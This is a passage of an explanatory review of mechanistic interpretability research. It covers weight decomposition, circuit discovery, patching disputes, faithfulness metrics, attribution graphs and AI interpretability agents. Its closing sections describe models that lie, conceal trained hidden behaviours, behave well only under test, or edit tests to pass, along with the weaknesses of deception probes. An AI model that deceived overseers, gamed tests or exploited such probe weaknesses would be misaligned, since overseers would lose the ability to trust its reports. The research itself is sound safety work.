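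A bigger weakness is that the removal test still fails when researchers search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so removing some combinations completely changes what the model predicts. The researchers argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, since a search can exploit tiny amounts of noise that would almost never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

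The number of subcomponents in use is stable, but the subcomponents themselves differ considerably between runs, as autoencoder features do. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) matched each subcomponent in one decomposition of this model to the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity of these matches was only 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions.

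The new definition of a mechanism also leaves part of the theoretical problem unsolved. It defines mechanisms as the components that result from trying to make them faithful, few and simple, but these aims can conflict, and researchers choose how much weight to give each. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Applying the method to larger models

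*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post by the researchers about their work, describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". It also says the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. In mid-2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still described the four-layer model as the largest to have been fully decomposed. Later work has decomposed only parts of larger models.

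Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the mechanisms a model uses on chosen inputs. A catch-all component for each matrix holds everything else. It stays on for ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs the researchers turn it down by varying amounts, so the subcomponents have to carry out the computation. Extracting what the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of the resulting 1,638 subcomponents still handled CSS fairly well but failed on English and other programming languages.

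They also tried a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens. Python programmers usually import the library numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", and the researchers found 248 subcomponents for these two completions. Removing a few of them erased either completion with almost no effect on other text. In a stricter test, they swapped the output directions of selected subcomponents, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training hadn't optimised for such swaps, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something the model uses. But short memorised phrases are easier to isolate than most knowledge, and even this model is tiny by current standards.

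Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a different version to decompose just one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They trained an autoencoder and a set of weight components together, so that each latent switches one component on or off. The components learn to reproduce the matrix's output, which gives a clearer training signal than the model's final predictions.

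In a test on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a language model had to pick out the example that didn't belong with a component's other examples. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the new components and 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, with components from the adversarial method. This casts doubt on the claim that the adversarial method is ready for larger models, although Cao and colleagues ran the method themselves and its inventors might have tuned it better.

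Cao and colleagues tried requiring the components to add up to the original weights and to withstand removal in any combination, but they dropped both requirements after finding mixed or negative effects. This makes their method closer to a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their method, but it also protects less against plausible but false decompositions.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method that uses the weights, called local loss landscape decomposition. Researchers look for directions in the weights that reconstruct the gradients for individual examples rather than the weights themselves.

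### How structure forms during training

Another approach is to watch a network's parts form as it learns. Survey co-authors Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, and Daniel Murfet, of the University of Melbourne, study this using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

The theory concerns how much a network's weights can vary without making its predictions much worse. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss stays below a small number ε as long as *w* is between −√ε and √ε. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the range is much wider, extending to the fourth root of ε in each direction. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. In general, the volume of weights that keep the loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.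 λ is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A low λ means many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that its weights need less precision.

For Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs up all possible settings of the weights, Watanabe showed that the preferred solution approximately minimises

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of examples and *L* the average loss. With few examples, a simple solution can win despite being less accurate. Suppose a second solution lowers the loss by 0.01 per example but has a λ that is higher by 10. It becomes preferable at about 9,100 examples. This gives a reason to expect learning to proceed in stages, with new structure appearing when the extra accuracy becomes worth the complexity.

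In a 2024 study that the survey cites, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of a small two-layer transformer. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages that matched changes in the model's behaviour. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and later developed the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. In a follow-up study, they estimated a separate coefficient for each head and found that the coefficients of heads with different functions tended to change differently during training.

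Researchers can use the method to find when structure forms, and sometimes roughly where. Its main weakness for decomposition is that they still have to choose the parts to measure, such as attention heads, in advance. The formula also describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, so applying it to these networks relies partly on experiments showing that the two behave alike. Sharkey and colleagues include singular learning theory among the theories that researchers have yet to turn into convenient interpretability tools or connect to existing tools.

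### Matching a network to a causal model

Atticus Geiger, another of the survey's authors, works on causal abstraction. In this approach, researchers propose a simple causal model of a task and test whether parts of the network play the same roles as the model's variables.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sums should be 3 and 9. If a certain group of activations holds this sum, copying those activations from the second run into the first should change the answer from 6 to 12, because 9 plus 3 is 12. This test is activation patching with an exact prediction. The more often the prediction holds across pairs of inputs, the better the causal model describes the network.

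Distributed alignment search, which Geiger helped develop, uses a linear subspace of the activations that needn't line up with particular neurons. Researchers train the subspace so that swapping its contents produces the predicted answers. In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a version of this method to study how Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, answers questions about whether a price falls between two limits. They found representations of two yes-or-no variables: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. Alpaca is much larger than any model anyone has fully decomposed by its weights, but the explanation covers only one narrow task.

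Sharkey and colleagues point out that causal abstraction hasn't yet produced standard "causal mediators", agreed units through which inputs affect outputs. This is partly because the framework is very general. A mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a subspace, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one. Researchers must also come up with the causal model first, so they may miss mechanisms that nobody would have guessed.

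If researchers could translate activations into variables in any way they liked, they could make almost any network appear to match almost any causal model. Restricting the search to linear subspaces limits this problem, but it brings back the assumption that networks represent concepts linearly. Causal abstraction is therefore better for testing a proposed division than for finding one.

### Training networks that are easier to divide

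Developers could also train a network so that its parts are easier to separate. Sharkey and colleagues describe many attempts to do this. Some researchers restrict activations to a fixed set of codes, and others divide the network into many small "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. Max Tegmark worked on training that encourages connections between nearby neurons. Sharkey has studied MLPs with a simpler form that is easier to analyse, and Heimersheim removed a normalisation step that complicates the analysis of transformers.

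SoLU, an activation function from 2022, discourages networks from spreading a feature over many neurons. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share in a softmax, which favours the largest values. If four neurons all have the value 4, each passes on only 1, but if one has the value 4 and the other three are at zero, it passes on about 3.8. More of the neurons became interpretable with SoLU, but superposition can still "sneak through" such restrictions, as Sharkey and colleagues put it.

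In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights much more severely in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. None of these researchers had helped write the survey, though they thanked seven people who had.

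They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

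Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, so the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result closely fits the survey's definition of understanding. However, the researchers had hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

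In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a clear role across all of a model's text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They accepted the rule only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance and restoring it elsewhere recovered little.

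About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. These two models were trained on very different text, so it is fairer to compare a sparse and an ordinary model with the same design and training data. In that pair, 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

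Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match frontier models, and they found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small networks that translated between their activations. They then changed the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

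## Tracing circuits and testing explanations

After dividing a network into parts, researchers have to work out what each part does and test whether they are right. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for often skipping the test and treating hypotheses as conclusions. This mistake is easy to make because a false explanation can look as convincing as a true one. In one of their examples, Bilal Chughtai, the survey's second author, and two colleagues explained in 2023 how small networks learn group operations, such as modular addition, and other researchers later gave a different explanation.

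Some researchers test their explanations thoroughly. One team working on an image model replaced the parts of a curve detector with simple handmade ones based on their explanation, to check whether the replacements did the same job.

### A neuron with three meanings

A common way to describe a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the pattern depended on the source of the text. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one source would have found a sensible label and had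 no reason to doubt it.

The researchers then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in activation space or a random draw. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and only 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction is meaningful within the network. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

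BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different cluster in each collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how often a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27 per cent of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in one of the Wikipedia collections. Only 7.4 per cent did so in both, when about 6 per cent would have done so by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

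A label that passes this test still only describes what correlates with a component's activity. Researchers have to change the component to find out what it does.

### What patching reveals and hides

In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Copying them from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France can change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Sharkey and colleagues point out that this identifies the parts of the model responsible for the difference between the two answers, but not the parts responsible for what the answers share, such as both being cities.

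Suppose one component detects the word "capital". Its activation is nearly the same for both prompts, so swapping it changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. To find this component, the researcher would need a prompt without that word, such as "the currency of France is". A patching result depends on which two prompts the researcher compares.

Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects together from gradients. It multiplies the gradient at a component's current value by the size of the change. Suppose the output is ReLU(*a* − 1) and *a* changes from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the method predicts no change, because the ReLU's input is negative at *a* = 0 and the gradient there is zero. If *a* changes from 3 to 0 instead, the method predicts a fall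 of 3, when the actual fall is 2.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over the whole path. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 2. This takes more computation because the gradient must be computed at many points. Sharkey and colleagues report that gradient methods work well in practice but leave open whether the approximations are good enough.

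### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If *h* is the activation in the run they want to change, *h*′ the activation in the other run and *v* a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

*h* + ((*h*′ − *h*) · *v*)*v*

This makes the activation match the other run along *v* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model's answer can change as expected even if *v* is not where the model stores the relevant information.

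Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Normally only the third value affects the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching the third value changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch works because it uses the difference in the first value between the runs to change the second value, which the network doesn't normally use.

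Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the name task they later used to test autoencoders, where the answer is "Mary" because "John" appears twice. To choose "Mary", the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained a direction in one MLP to control this information. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average, although patching the entire MLP didn't reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent.

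They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the test. Patching it reduced the preference by 141 per cent, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 128 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that had no effect.

Disconnected directions are common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which would explain why ROME's edits often worked in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

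Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test would also reject the third hidden value in the copying network, even though it carries the signal. Removing the part of that value's direction that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample works only if the remaining vector keeps its shortened length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, to strengthen their case, but rescaling restores the output to 5. However, the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it also passes the test. The evidence from GPT-2 matters more, because a network with a single output number is too simple for the test to tell good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues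 also acknowledge that the roles of the three values are artificial, since a different choice of coordinates would swap them.

Wu and colleagues object to that evidence too, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model's confidence in the right name fell from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, Makelov and colleagues' measure would show a reduction of about 50 per cent, even though the answer stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer this more sensitive measure because several components often contribute to one answer, and three of this strength would together change it.

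The two teams got nearly the same measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent of the time in the MLP. The teams disagree about what a successful patch proves. Someone who only wants to control the model can use any direction that works. But a claim about how the model normally chooses the name needs more evidence, and the warning from Makelov and colleagues holds for such claims. The survey cites the warning and notes that Wu and colleagues contest it. Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both co-wrote the survey.

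### Finding a circuit

Researchers usually combine these tools in a procedure called circuit discovery, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into five steps:

1. Choose a task the model can do and collect examples of it.
2. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them.
3. Use patching or gradients to find the nodes and edges that matter for the task.
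4. Guess what each of them does, test the guess with an experiment, and repeat until the explanation holds up.
5. Compare the finished circuit with the full model.

The best-known result is a circuit of 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John. Some heads in the middle layers signal where the repeated name is. Later heads use this signal to attend to the other name instead and copy it to the end of the sentence.

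In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with a program called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and patches each edge in turn to see whether it matters. The fourth step still relies on researchers' intuition. Papers rarely describe the explanations that failed, so readers can't easily tell how many the researchers tried.

For the last step, researchers use three standards: faithfulness, minimality and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary and complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. The whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, so faithfulness and completeness mean little unless the circuit is also small.

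### How the test changes the score

To measure faithfulness, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see how well the model still does the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The circuit alone produced 87 per cent of the full model's gap.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who all later co-wrote the survey, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They varied whether they disabled whole nodes or single edges, whether they did so at every token or only at the tokens the circuit specifies, and whether they replaced the disabled activations with an average over many sentences or with values from one other sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version that best matched the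 circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, with edges disabled at particular tokens, had a median score well over 100 per cent. Seven earlier studies of circuits had all used different combinations, so their scores aren't comparable.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave their circuit lower scores than averaging the percentages would have.

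The example also shows how a circuit can match the model on average and be wrong on every prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Sharkey and colleagues think this supports their doubts about starting from a task that people have chosen.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers with weights compiled from known programs. In one that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, an attention head needs each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the head's input with that from another text preserves this information and makes the connection look unnecessary, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection look essential.

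In an earlier comparison, the search programs seemed to make mistakes, but they replaced activations with those from other inputs, while the right answer was the circuit required under the zero test. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the programs and the right answer, all three programs found the right circuit. They conclude that the test is part of the definition of the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next has to use a test that removes that mechanism too. A score means little unless the researcher also explains exactly how it was measured and why.

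### Backup components and easy tasks

Some components become active only when others fail. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and a later head adds 2.5 points if the first one is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only half a point, so patching can miss components that the model relies on. Other components lower the right answer's score, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. A search for components that improve performance will leave these out, although they are part of how the model normally works.

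Sharkey and colleagues also criticise what they call "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers deliberately choose tasks that are easy to define and study. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Choosing such tasks makes circuit discovery look easier than it is, and attempts to explain less convenient behaviour have been less successful.

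### Known answers, shared models and benchmarks

One remedy is to test methods on networks whose workings researchers already know. Researchers can build these by compiling a program into weights or by training an ordinary network so that chosen parts play specific roles. They can then see when a method gives wrong answers. But a compiled network may be much tidier than one that learned from text, so success on it doesn't show that a method will work on a language model.

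Sharkey and colleagues also want researchers to agree on a few networks to study in depth, as biologists did with fruit flies and mice. An ideal network would be open, need little compute to run and be typical of many others, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. Researchers could then share tools and check one another's explanations. GPT-2 and the modular-addition transformer have filled this role so far, but neither meets all the criteria. By focusing on a few networks, however, the field could become very good at explaining small models without learning much about the ones that matter for safety.

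Benchmarks let researchers compare whole methods. *MIB* (2025), a mechanistic interpretability benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests methods for finding circuits and for finding causal variables that researchers already know. Its results support earlier findings that attribution methods are valuable, but cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to find those variables. Mueller and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark as new methods appear.

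The benchmark makes scores comparable, which is progress on the survey's request for standard comparisons, but a shared test isn't necessarily right for every purpose. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out, this one ranks circuits by two measures of faithfulness, so it tests whether a method has found the right parts rather than whether anyone has explained them correctly.

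### Several explanations for one network

These remedies mostly assume that a network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They wanted to know whether they could tell which method the network used by applying the usual standards.

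They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that played the role of each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The numbers are large partly because researchers have to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes "or" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, but "and" if it is between 1 and 2. Later neurons often don't rule out either reading.

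When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

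The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many of the circuits must overlap heavily, and the researchers accepted any circuit that gave the right answers, even if it wasn't minimal or complete. There are also very few ways to prove an explanation wrong in a network with two binary inputs. Language models learn far more tasks, so fewer explanations might fit them. But nobody has shown that only one would remain, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

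Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and neither has to be wrong. Under the survey's definition, two explanations that are equally useful in practice would both count as understanding. Méloux and colleagues suggest that Wu's reply to Makelov relies on the same idea, because it defends explanations that allow prediction and control. But two explanations could agree on every input tested and disagree on a new one, and a researcher who had found only one of them would have no warning.

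### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder that reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. The transcoder they used had 30 million latents. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how the active latents influenced one another and the answer, then removed the weakest connections and grouped related latents by hand.

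One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and these combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, which then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the latents before measuring these effects.

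This is much closer to what the survey asked for, since Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. Some of their tests are weaker than they look, though, because the method guarantees that direct effects match the graph for latents up to the layer where the researchers intervene. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model did. Each graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic also says that some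 of the mechanisms in the graphs may be artefacts of the tools.

When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although testing it can take longer. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version for popular open-weight models, so other researchers can now draw and check these graphs.

### AI agents as interpreters

An hour or two per prompt is still far too slow to cover everything a model does, so researchers want AI to do more of the work. Language models have written labels for neurons and latents since 2023, but people chose the experiments. In 2026 several teams tested agents that choose the experiments themselves.

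Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits that other researchers had found. For each component, the agent proposed three to five explanations, chose experiments such as patching or inspecting attention patterns, and revised the explanations based on the results. It made about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones for six combinations of task and model.

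The agent's explanations were competitive with the human ones, but letting it design experiments brought no consistent benefit. A simpler system, which gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation straight away, did about equally well.

Haklay and colleagues found good reasons to distrust both scores. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The published answers also weren't always right, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

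As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether components with the same description can replace one another inside the model. This test needs no human reference answer, and memorising papers wouldn't help much in passing it. They present it only as a first step. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces what it calls the first benchmark for agents that explain circuits, and reports that explaining circuits still largely depends on people.

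Agents may also do well without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues note that some interpretability agents rely only on a model's behaviour. They also report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not given agents a clear advantage. Better agents could therefore speed up interpretability research even if its tools contribute nothing.

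## Reading a model's internals for signs of unsafe behaviour

Developers can sometimes detect that a model is doing something dangerous without being able to explain how the model does it. Sharkey and colleagues see this kind of detection as interpretability's comparative advantage, because other fields already work on changing what models do. Behaviour alone can mislead, since a model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test looks the same during the test as one that always behaves well. Sharkey and colleagues add that even shallow methods that only find correlations could help now, without full reverse engineering. They also suggest that knowledge of a model's internals could help red-teamers, who deliberately look for its failures.

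### Recognising deception and causing it

Sharkey and colleagues name two weaknesses of probes. A probe can only find a concept that researchers have already defined and illustrated with data, so a probe for false statements may miss a model that misleads people with true ones. A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

The second weakness matters for detecting deception. A model that helps someone spot a fraudulent email has to represent deception without deceiving anyone, and a probe may respond just as it would if the model were lying. Sharkey and colleagues therefore distinguish recognising deception from causing it, but they think a detector that flags both may still be useful. A model that lies on purpose presumably recognises the lie, so the detector should miss few cases, and a person or a slower monitor can check what it flags if there aren't too many false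 alarms.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags results that a model reached by an unusual mechanism. It would avoid the first weakness because nobody has to define the danger in advance. For example, it might catch a coding agent that edits a program's tests to make them pass, when it normally fixes the program. Developers would need a reliable way to tell mechanisms apart and a record of the mechanisms the model uses when it behaves well. If the model had already cheated when that record was made, cheating would look normal. Developers would also have to distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty, such as an unfamiliar programming language. Nobody has yet fully decomposed a large model by its weights, so most practical work has used probes.

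### Probes for deception

In February 2025, a month after the survey's preprint, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published a linear probe for strategic deception. Three of the four, including Goldowsky-Dill, had co-written the survey. They gave a model factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and told it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They trained the probe to identify from the model's activations which instruction it had been given. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe had to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that the probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

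Developers using a probe must also choose the score at which it flags a response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set this threshold so that about 1 per cent of harmless responses would exceed it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the harmless responses instead of first averaging them within each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test, down from 96 per cent.

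The probe also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B, its AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing, on a test that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. They then tried other pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the best single pair raised the average AUC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797. They recommend training a separate probe for each threat of concern, which helps only with threats the developer has foreseen.

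Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, but such scores can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that scored perfectly on a small model's lies about geography, science and history, even when trained on only one of those subjects. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

A probe can also have a high AUC but a low detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent of the deceptive runs. If one run in 10,000 were deceptive and the same false-alarm rate held for whole runs, a million runs would produce about 19 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts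 of another, Gemini, so it must have detected GLM-4.7-Flash recognising deception rather than deceiving anyone itself.

### Models trained to lie

Most tests of lie detectors use models that researchers have told to lie. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training might represent its lies differently, or might not be lying. For example, a model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe this, or may produce the words automatically.

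Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to rule this out. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours that the models discuss in their written reasoning but deny in their answers. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It chose the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the belief that the model denied.

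Across 31 models, detection of ordinary prompted lies tended to be better in more capable models, but it fell sharply on the trained liars. Detection was measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe dropped from 0.85 to 0.52, and a new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", dropped from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was again the threshold, because both probes still had an AUC of 0.75, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection of lies favoured it.

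Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors contribute some evidence to a wider audit. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95 per cent probability that it doesn't think it has a certain goal. Testing the strong hope is also circular, because researchers can only include lies that they can detect in some other way.

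Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their larger probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

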